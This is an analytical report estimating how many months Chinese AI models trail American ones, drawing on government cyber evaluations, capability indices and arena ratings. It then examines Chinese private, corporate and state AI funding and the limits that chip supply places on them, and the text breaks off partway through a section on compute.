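Governments have looked hardest at hacking, because defenders can use the lag there to estimate how long they have to prepare. The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then ten runs at a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

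The Chinese models were further behind on the longer task, a simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old models on the short tasks, but in the attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. V4 Pro did worse in the attack than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Either problem would concern a company that wants an AI agent to work unattended for hours.

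The British agency UK AISI and the American agency CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives scores but does not estimate the lag in months. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

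K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Its overall rating for hacking has a wide margin of error because the agencies could run only a few tests on Moonshot's setup and based the rating on ExploitBench alone.

Its successor did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the October model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new and better-defended networks. That is a lag of about four months, or five going by when Kimi's weights were released. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

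### Epoch's index and Raschka's count of days

Epoch AI, a research group, follows the two countries over a longer period with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds one term to the formula that CAISI uses:

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The new term, α, is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Equally hard benchmarks can differ greatly in how well they separate models of similar capability. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which is equally difficult. Epoch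 rates a model only if it has at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low.

By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. In Epoch AI's data, which include models up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Another Epoch AI series compares open models with closed ones from any country. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind on average, or 8 ECI points. The two averages cover different groups of models and different periods, so they do not show that China's lag fell from seven months to four. The lag also varies between individual models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level the frontier had passed five months earlier with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

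An old model's ECI score can also change when new results come in, because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6 in the data for the US-China series and 146.5 in the data for the open-closed series. The difference is small, but it is about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released a month apart. The scores are therefore not precise enough to support lags quoted to a tenth of a month.

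In the latest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag in days using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 to track models over time on one scale. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Measured to 3 December instead, the lag was 93 days, because a lag measured to the present grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro had 337.

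Raschka's earlier figures do not show the lag shrinking steadily. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, but Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, had been only 71 days behind in 2024. Dating a model by the release of its weights also lengthens the lag for anyone willing to use Moonshot's own service. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already rated K3.1 Pro by 27 October, so those customers had waited at most 56 days.

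### Why Kimi K3 has several lags

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points on its main measure, the Intelligence Index, and called it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The same model looks anything from level with the frontier to six months behind it:

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's set of agent benchmarks, August 2026 | Possibly none |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, between neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 months |
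| The same index, between trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from the release of the weights | 95 days |
| Preliminary ECI, between neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| The same ECI, between trend lines | 6.1 months |

On the Intelligence Index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days (1.6 months) old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days (1.2 months) old. For the ECI, scaling01 combined Epoch's first results with Moonshot's own and got a score of 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March.

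The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the time between those two releases. The score itself had a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's spring scores, the bottom of that interval matches models from December 2025 and the top matches GPT-5.5, from late April, so the lag could have been about three to seven months. Raschka's 95 days are near the lower end.

Much of the difference between the two indices comes from what they include. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index by scaling01's count, and K3 is very good at both. It came first on an Artificial Analysis test of automating office software. In the ECI, hard benchmarks carry more information about general ability, and K3 did poorly on one of the hardest, FrontierMath, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own choice of tests favored K3 even more. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on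 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which the company published results, but 24 of the 35 tested agents or vision, and none tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics.

Held-out tests also matter, because developers can practise for a public benchmark by training on tasks that closely resemble it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight in its index to tests with hidden answers "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA-Diamond, on which the best models could hardly improve. It went further in late October, and 60% of the index now rests on private tests or hidden answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 just before the October change, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It scored 46 on the new version, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The gap between the best open model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not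 changed.

That jump is suggestive, but Artificial Analysis changed more than the secrecy of its tests. It also added harder ones and dropped an office-work test on which K3 had beaten Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second only to Fable 5, with 1543 points to 1574, on AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects that nobody could practise for because it is fully private. Chinese models therefore do well on some kinds of unfamiliar work and badly on others, and distillation may contribute to the unevenness.

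A test by Surge AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, points the other way. *DAYJOB* consists of 60 software tasks that call for a senior engineer's judgement, such as choosing a design or spotting a hidden risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.2%, although the two were level on the Progress Index. With so few tasks the margin of error is wide, but a factor of two is hard to dismiss. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, and it was only four points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the new Intelligence Index. China's best models are therefore months behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but already close to Google's.

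Another part of the explanation is that a model can often raise its score by writing out more reasoning before it answers, and most indices do not penalize this. K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens to complete the older Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase. Mowshowitz notes that all of Moonshot's published scores for K3 came from its maximum effort setting, where K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did on similar tests.

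Experience with the models supports the longer estimates. Cloutier and colleagues thought that K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the limits of benchmarks. About five months is a better estimate of K3's lag in general ability in July 2026 than five weeks. A customer who mainly wanted coding and office work, and did not mind waiting for answers, could reasonably have thought the gap was much smaller.

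### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 puts America's lead over China at 2.7%. The figure is based on ratings from people who compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one, which raises the winner's rating. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

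The percentage has no meaning, because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every model's rating, each model would win as often as before, but the American lead would drop to 1.6%. If they subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would rise to 8.4%.

The American model leads by 39 points. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning a vote, its odds are 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1, so it should win about 56% of comparisons. That lead is small but real, and it reflects popularity with voters. Most people's questions are not hard enough to expose the differences that showed up on PortBench or FrontierMath, so two models can be nearly tied in the votes even when one is months behind in what it can do.

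Kai-Fu Lee's estimate that Chinese models are 90–95% as capable as American ones has a similar weakness. A percentage would make sense if it compared how many tasks the models solved, but it would change with the tasks. According to CAISI's figures, V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5's score on one mathematics contest but scored 45% as high on hacking.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 is eight months behind American models, which is at the high end of recent estimates. CAISI is not a disinterested party, because it is part of the US government, which treats China's AI industry as a rival. The government could use a long lag as proof that its chip controls work, or a short one as a reason to tighten them.

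The best reason to trust CAISI's estimates is that others have reached similar results. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking overlap with CAISI's, although Britain is a close American ally and the two agencies test models together. Cloutier and colleagues are more independent, and their estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 is the same as CAISI's. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. And it has published findings that favour Chinese companies, including that V4 cost less to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

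Private tests are harder to defend because outsiders have to take them on trust. CAISI built PortBench itself and, as of May, had only promised a full description. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, but while they are secret, nobody else can check whether they happen to suit American models. This objection affects only part of the result, because V4 was also far behind on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which belong to the ARC Prize Foundation rather than CAISI, and on the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive, which anyone can run.

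CAISI's weighting deserves more criticism than it gets. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles and the only benchmark for abstract reasoning, counted as much as all three mathematics contests together. Another defensible weighting, such as equal weight for every benchmark, would probably have shortened V4's estimated lag. But the mathematics contests were so easy for all the models that the results could hardly have separated the models under any weighting.

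CAISI may also not have got the best out of the Chinese models. Getting a model to perform at its best can take special prompts, settings and software, and American testers may know the American models better. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai had published. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used Z.ai's own prompt, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. In V4's evaluation, it ran all the models in the same plain agent software with the same token limits. This treats the models equally, but it may hold back a model that needs a lot of tokens to do well. It also means that Anthropic's models were tested without Claude Code, the tool that many customers use them with.

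AISI did no special work to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. If CAISI also underestimated V4 slightly, the model's real lag was somewhat under eight months. But V4's poor results were too far below the frontier for better prompting to close the whole gap.

One of CAISI's choices favours the American side more plainly. It tested the leading American models on hacking with their outer safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do. The public versions block many such requests. The measured gap is the right one for judging what each country can build, but a customer testing the security of its own network may get less help from the public American models than the tested versions would give.

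### Models that the counts leave out

Nearly all of these lags run from one public release to another. If developers finish models well before they release them, the lag between what the two sides actually have is

public lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

American companies can take months to release a finished model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The public waited about three and a half months, until 9 June, for Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview. If OpenAI also held back the models that K3 matched for three and a half months, and Moonshot released K3 at once, the ECI lag of about five months between releases would mean a lag of more than eight months in development. Both assumptions are extreme, since few American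 models wait that long and Moonshot must have spent some time on testing too.

Counting unreleased American models does not always change the backward lag. Mythos Preview, for example, was so far ahead of K3 that including it does not change the date when the frontier first reached K3's level. It matters a great deal for the forward lag, because China has yet to match it. Public release dates are the right ones to use for a customer choosing a model, such as a bank in São Paulo, because the bank cannot buy a model that Anthropic has not released.

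Leaving out closed Chinese models can bias the count in the other direction. Raschka's count and AISI's comparison cover only open models, and CAISI's full assessments included only Chinese models whose weights it could download. If the best Chinese model at a given moment is closed, China is closer to the frontier than these figures imply. In spring 2026, the best Chinese model was probably open. Epoch, which does rate closed Chinese models, gave Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview a score of 150.2 and the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, 151.6. The bias has become a greater concern since Alibaba returned to a closed flagship in November.

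## How much money China is putting in

Chinese developers came within months of the frontier on budgets that appear much smaller than American ones, though the size of the gap depends on whose money one counts. Investors put money into private start-ups, companies raise it by selling shares on a stock exchange, large technology groups spend it on chips and data centres, and the state provides it through funds, contracts and discounts. A figure for any one of these is easily mistaken for China's total, and adding them up could count the same money more than once. For example, a state fund may buy shares in a start-up, which then spends the cash on renting Alibaba's servers.

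### The 23-to-1 ratio

The best-known comparison comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The gap is wider for generative AI, which includes chatbots and coding tools, at $163.6 billion to $1.5 billion, or about 110 to one.

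The $12.4 billion figure for private investment in China comes from Quid, whose database records venture capital, private equity and similar deals for AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes shares sold to the public and anything companies spend out of their own earnings, so Alibaba could use its profits to double its data centres without changing the total. Stanford HAI warns that the comparison probably understates China's spending because it also leaves out government funds.

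A handful of huge deals make up much of the American figure. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, more than three times the total Quid recorded for China that year, and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September also exceeded that total. These deals belong in the comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic are the companies that Moonshot and DeepSeek have to compete with. The gap was unusually wide in 2025, though. From 2013 to 2024, American AI companies attracted about $471 billion, roughly four times the $119 billion or so that Chinese ones attracted. In 2025, American investment grew by 160% and Chinese investment by 32%.

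### Moonshot and DeepSeek raise billions

Chinese start-ups have raised far more in 2026. Moonshot was valued at $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025 and was seeking money at a valuation of $30 billion by early June, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026). It raised much less than that in cash, with about $2 billion from a round negotiated in May and closed in June, then $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion. It had sought only $1–2 billion in the July round, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). It then immediately sought more at a valuation of $50 billion.

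Moonshot's revenue is growing quickly from a low base. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). This figure projects current subscriptions and regular usage over a full year, rather than counting money already earned. TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* reports that more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue came from its API and that the number of paying users abroad was rising.

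That headline compares Moonshot's revenue curve to Anthropic's early one, but the two companies are still very far apart in size. Stanford HAI puts annualised revenue around the start of 2026 at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. At that rate, Anthropic was taking in more each week than Moonshot would in a year at its June rate.

Both Moonshot figures predate the release of Kimi K3. Since then, Moonshot has been talking to Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue if they host its models, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Such deals would be directly relevant to the supply test, because Moonshot would earn money from customers it doesn't have the chips to serve itself.

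DeepSeek needed outside investors less because it grew out of the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. When it raised money in June 2026, Liang led the round personally and so kept control of the company. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors the aim was still artificial general intelligence. This suggests that DeepSeek's investors have little power to push it to make a profit sooner. China Money Network put DeepSeek's value at around $74 billion in September.

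If DeepSeek completes the $12 billion round reported in October, that round and Moonshot's two will total $17.5 billion, well above Quid's total for all Chinese AI companies in 2025. Moonshot's $5.5 billion alone is more than three times what Quid recorded for Chinese generative AI that year. The Chinese figure in the 23-to-1 ratio is therefore out of date, but the ratio may not have narrowed, because American companies have also kept raising money.

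### Listings in Hong Kong

Z.ai, which listed on 8 January 2026, had a market value of $66 billion by September. That is more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million.

A company receives cash when it sells new shares, but not when investors trade existing ones, so its market value is not money it can spend. A high share price still helps, because the company can raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake. At a market value of $66 billion, Z.ai could raise $1 billion by giving up about 1.5% of the company. If the price falls before Z.ai needs the money, it would have to give up more.

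Z.ai may need a lot of money. Alibaba's accounts give an idea of how much a Chinese developer can lose, because Alibaba reports its model laboratory and Qwen apps as a separate division. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that the division took in 4.4 billion yuan (about $660 million) and lost 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier it had lost 3.4 billion yuan. Alibaba blamed heavier investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app. Alibaba can cover such losses with income from its online shops, which Z.ai doesn't have.

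Moonshot filed confidentially for its own Hong Kong listing around the start of September. China Money Network reports a target of $3 billion, while Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, gives $5 billion. Moonshot's banks include Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank. Constantin points out that American export controls restricted chips but not capital, so Western banks can help finance a company that isn't allowed to buy Nvidia's best products.

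Some of the obstacles to foreign investment come from Beijing. Chinese start-ups have often used an overseas holding company so that foreign funds can buy in easily. Moonshot had one, but new Chinese rules required it to unwind that structure before it could list, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. An entity in mainland China now owns the company, which gives Chinese regulators more control over its ownership.

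In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new stock (about $10 billion), a larger sale than any Moonshot is planning, and promised to spend all of it on AI, mostly on infrastructure. Investors have not rewarded the strategy. By 20 November, Alibaba's shares had lost about 43% since the start of the year, and the index of Hong Kong technology stocks hit its lowest point of 2026 that day, according to ifeng's *阿里三季度财报* (2026). Two weeks later, MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% around the release of M4. Investors seem more willing to fund a promising model than the data centres to run it, although a supplier to foreign customers needs data centres most.

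### What the big companies spend

Capital expenditure is company spending on things that last, here mainly data centres and their chips. Alibaba said in 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Some sources give this as $53 billion and others as $56 billion, because the yuan has risen.

Alibaba's spending has run well ahead of the three-year plan. Its capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan in April–June 2026, 75% more than a year before (Chan Ho-him, 2026, *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows*). In July–September it was 50.5 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion, an increase of 60% (陈, 2026, *阿里最新财报*). The two quarters total about $17.6 billion, nearly a third of the plan in six months. At that pace, a full year's spending would be about $35 billion, twice the plan's yearly average.

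Alibaba's spending increase looks bigger than it is for two reasons. The total covers the whole group, which also runs supermarkets. Alibaba also attributed part of the rise to higher prices for chip components, so some of the extra money did not buy more equipment.

The American comparison comes from the testimony that Kyle Chan gave to Congress in April 2026, which set Alibaba's plan of over $53 billion beside the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft intended to spend in 2026. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 12, but this compares four companies with one and a single year with three. A fairer calculation goes as follows:

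1. Alibaba's plan works out at just under $18 billion a year.
2. The American companies' plans average $162.5 billion each for the year, about nine times as much.
3. At its actual pace of $35 billion a year, Alibaba spends a little over a fifth of the American average, a ratio of 4.6.

Alibaba's spending is only part of China's total, because Tencent and ByteDance also build data centres. If, as a rough assumption, each of them spent as much as Alibaba, the three would together spend about $106 billion a year, a sixth of what the four American companies spend. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, which suggests a somewhat smaller gap.

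Adding capital expenditure to Stanford's figures makes the American total about 20 times the Chinese one if Alibaba, at its current pace, is the only Chinese company added, and about eight times if three companies spend at that pace. Both estimates combine figures from different years and count some money twice, since start-ups use their investors' cash to rent the data centres that capital expenditure pays for. Still, eight to one is a better guess at the overall gap than 23 to one.

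Some of these figures are plans and others are actual spending, and it would be misleading to compare an American company's plans with a Chinese company's spending, or the reverse, without saying so. The $650 billion was a plan in early 2026. Chan's figure of about $80 billion for Microsoft's spending in 2025 was also a plan, since it comes from a Microsoft post dated 3 January of that year. Alibaba's quarterly figures are for money it has already spent.

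The same amount of money also buys less computing power in China than in America. The AI Futures Project estimated that export controls add around 60% to the cost of compute in China. If so, Alibaba's $35 billion buys what about $22 billion would buy in America, and the average American company can buy more than seven times as much computing power as Alibaba, although it spends only 4.6 times as much. Capital expenditure also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because rent is a running cost, so a Chinese company could have more computing power than its capital expenditure would buy.

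### What the state provides

China invests public money in companies mainly through government guidance funds. A ministry or a local government puts in some money, other investors add theirs, and the fund's managers buy stakes in companies in industries the state favours. Each fund is supposed to serve the government's priorities and also earn a return, which it can do because it owns shares rather than giving grants.

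Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The AI portion alone is more than the $131.8 billion of private AI investment that Quid recorded in China from 2013 to 2025. For the United States, Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024. Adding public money to private investment lowers the long-run ratio of American to Chinese AI funding from 5.7 to about 2.5.

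That last ratio overstates China's position. The figures cover different periods, and deals that guidance funds and venture capitalists made together may be counted in both Chinese totals. The kinds of support also differ, since American contracts pay for research and services while guidance funds buy shares. Most importantly, the $184 billion estimate ends in 2023, the year Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, so very little of that money can have gone into today's large language models.

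The table puts the comparisons side by side. The capital expenditure rows compare the average of the four American companies with Alibaba alone.

| What is counted | United States ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | 163.6 | 1.5 | 110 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| Capital expenditure per company, yearly, planned | 162.5 | 18 | 9 |
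| The same, with Alibaba's actual pace in April–September 2026 | 162.5 | 35 | 4.6 |
| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 |
| Private and public money, differing periods | 777.7 | 315.8 | 2.5 |

In March 2025, Beijing announced a national venture fund that is planned to reach $138 billion and will invest in other technologies as well as AI. Kyle Chan names robots and other physical uses of AI as one of its key targets. If the fund invested the full amount evenly over ten years, a common lifetime for a venture fund, it would put about $14 billion a year into all the technologies it covers. That is more than all private Chinese AI investment in 2025, but less than half of Alibaba's current annual spending.

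Other state support does not appear in investment statistics. Under the "AI Plus" initiative, the government wants to build AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, schools and public services. Hospital networks and city governments under pressure to adopt AI become customers for companies that sell models, and their contracts can be worth as much as an investment. Local governments have also helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. In its five-year plan for 2026–2030, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially in semiconductors. Makers of chipmaking equipment also receive government support.

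Much of the state's money will go to factories, robots and chip equipment, and a company like Moonshot will benefit only indirectly. Little of this effort is aimed at building the world's best model, as one would expect from Chan's account of China's priorities.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China describe a bigger role for the state. In a joint report published in November 2026, they wrote that leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The committees' chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and DJI's drones, which were cheap enough to spread across America before the federal government acted. The chairmen want the United States to build its own alternative, so they have a reason to stress how unfair the competition is.

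Their claims hold up unevenly:

- State-owned shareholders are real. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, took part in Moonshot's round of over $2 billion in May 2026. But so did the food-delivery company Meituan and the private equity firm CPE, and Moonshot's other backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China.
- The losses are real too, at least at Alibaba. The money to cover them comes from Alibaba's shoppers and shareholders, with no sign in its results that the state is paying.
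- State investment funds have put large sums into Chinese AI, as the $184 billion shows, but that estimate does not reveal how much they hold in today's leading developers.
- Subsidised compute is the hardest claim to check from outside. Even where cheap power or discounted computing time exists, it first has to make up for the extra cost that export controls impose. A 30% discount on compute that costs 60% more than in America would still leave the developer paying 12% more than an American rival.

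On this evidence, the state is one of several investors in China's model developers, and they do not depend on it to survive. Moonshot raised far more than it had asked for in July because investors had just seen K3. A company that relied on political favour would not have needed a good model to raise money.

State support also comes with conditions that could put off foreign customers. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting access from abroad to China's most advanced models. It also says that China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". These policies would conflict, and a foreign customer would want to know which one Beijing will follow before signing a long contract.

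### Is the state's money wasted?

A sceptic can make a good case that the state's money is being spent badly. Guidance funds are meant to serve state strategy as well as earn a return, so they can always excuse a bad investment as a strategic one. Local officials have reason to want an AI company of their own, which would spread money and scarce chips across too many developers. And the most successful companies seem to have had the least state help. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and most of Moonshot's known backers are private. Guidance funds had put $184 billion into AI companies before either company became famous. If the funds were good at picking winners, more of the successful companies should have come from their portfolios.

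An industry can still gain from investments that lose money. When a subsidised company fails, its engineers move to other jobs and another tenant takes over its data centre. Private venture capital is similar in that most start-ups fail and the returns from a few cover the losses on the rest. The sceptic may also be judging the spending by the wrong measure. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, the lack of a state-created company like Moonshot doesn't prove that the spending failed.

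Chips are the best example of China's industrial policy working. Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to Kyle Chan, while Nvidia had held 90% or more of the market before 2023. Industrial policy doesn't explain the whole shift, because Washington had banned Nvidia's best chips from China, which removed much of the competition. But Chinese chipmakers could hardly have filled the gap so fast if they had started from nothing, and Beijing had been backing the industry for decades.

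Both arguments are partly right, one about models and the other about chips. Private money has paid for most model development so far, and much of the state's earlier AI spending probably did little for the current developers. Long-term state funding has a clearer purpose in chips, which take many years and enormous factories, and much of what looks like waste today could turn out to have been worthwhile.

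### Whether money is what holds China back

A frontier training programme costs much more than training one model, because the developer also pays for failed experiments, data preparation and testing, and then for running the finished model. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic about $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI figures reproduced by Stanford HAI. Research and development took about half of OpenAI's total and $4.1 billion of Anthropic's. The rest went on serving customers.

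Moonshot's two funding rounds in 2026 would cover about 16 months of research compute at Anthropic's 2025 rate of spending, and DeepSeek's $12 billion would cover nearly three years. These companies can therefore afford a serious programme by last year's standards, but the American companies' bills have surely grown since. Anthropic can also pay much of its bill out of revenue, while Moonshot has to keep raising money from investors. Alibaba's capital expenditure is running at about twice OpenAI's compute bill for 2025, although it shares the resulting servers with many cloud customers.

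Staying a few months behind the leaders costs much less than leading. Moonshot released K3 between closing a $2 billion round in late June 2026 and a $3.5 billion round in late July, so it must have paid for most of K3's training with earlier and probably much smaller sums. The money from those two rounds is mostly for K3's successors and for serving customers. If the past two years are a guide, having smaller budgets than American companies have will not by itself stop Chinese companies from passing the capability test.

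A shortage of chips already limits what Chinese AI companies can supply more than a shortage of money does. Moonshot closed a $3.5 billion funding round in late July, just after it had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone.

The clearest evidence that money is not the main limit for Alibaba and Tencent came in November 2026, when both companies quickly changed their plans after Washington published a new rule on advanced chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, and that capital expenditure might fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Wu expected Alibaba's cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% in 2027, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions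 "unfortunate" and said that Tencent's next model would take longer to train, according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026).

Alibaba still does not have money to spare. In July–September 2026, its operations generated 15.7 billion yuan in cash, less than a third of its capital expenditure. Its free cash flow, which is roughly what remains after such spending, was minus 34.5 billion yuan. It reported a profit of 64.4 billion yuan, but this came mainly from gains on investments, and a rise in the value of shares Alibaba still holds provides no cash to buy servers. Wu told investors to expect positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. Because Alibaba's share price has fallen so far, it would also have to sell a larger share of the company than before to raise another $10 billion.

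The start-ups are limited by both money and chips. Kyle Chan attributes Chinese laboratories' smaller supply of compute to export controls and limited capital. Each shortage worsens the other, because a developer without enough chips turns customers away, earns less, and then has less to spend on chips. Anthropic benefits from the reverse process, in which more chips let it serve more customers and earn more to spend on chips.

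Chinese companies have paid more for scarce chips, but Nvidia's newest ones cannot legally be sold to them at any price, and paying more for smuggled or rented ones brings more legal risk. They can instead spend money on making substitutes, which is slower. Alibaba expects to rely mainly on its own chip unit, T-Head, for new AI computing power after 2027 and will invest heavily to expand production, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). Wu described 2027 and the first half of 2028 as the company's heaviest period of investment, so the possible cuts concern its longer-term plans. How much computing power Alibaba gets for that money will depend on how many good chips Chinese factories can make.

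## How Chinese developers get foreign chips, and what export controls do

Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Blablová and Rahman's Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese developers bought some of their American chips before the US government banned those chips, and others later under licence. They also rent chips in data centres abroad, and smugglers supply the rest. In one week of November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped its licensed sales, the US government restricted chip rentals, and the Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia.

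### How much compute China has

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects that America will have about eight times as much AI compute as China at the end of 2026. Its report, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), puts the average lead of the top five American developers at ten to one. Other recent estimates of the national ratio are close to eight to one. Dan Wang gave seven to one in Freedom Frequency in November, Parrack gave nine to one in October, and the forecasts in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, start at six to one.

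Companies rarely publish how many chips they own, so analysts have to build these ratios from indirect evidence:

1. They estimate how many chips of each type each side has, using sales figures, trade statistics and assumptions about smuggling.
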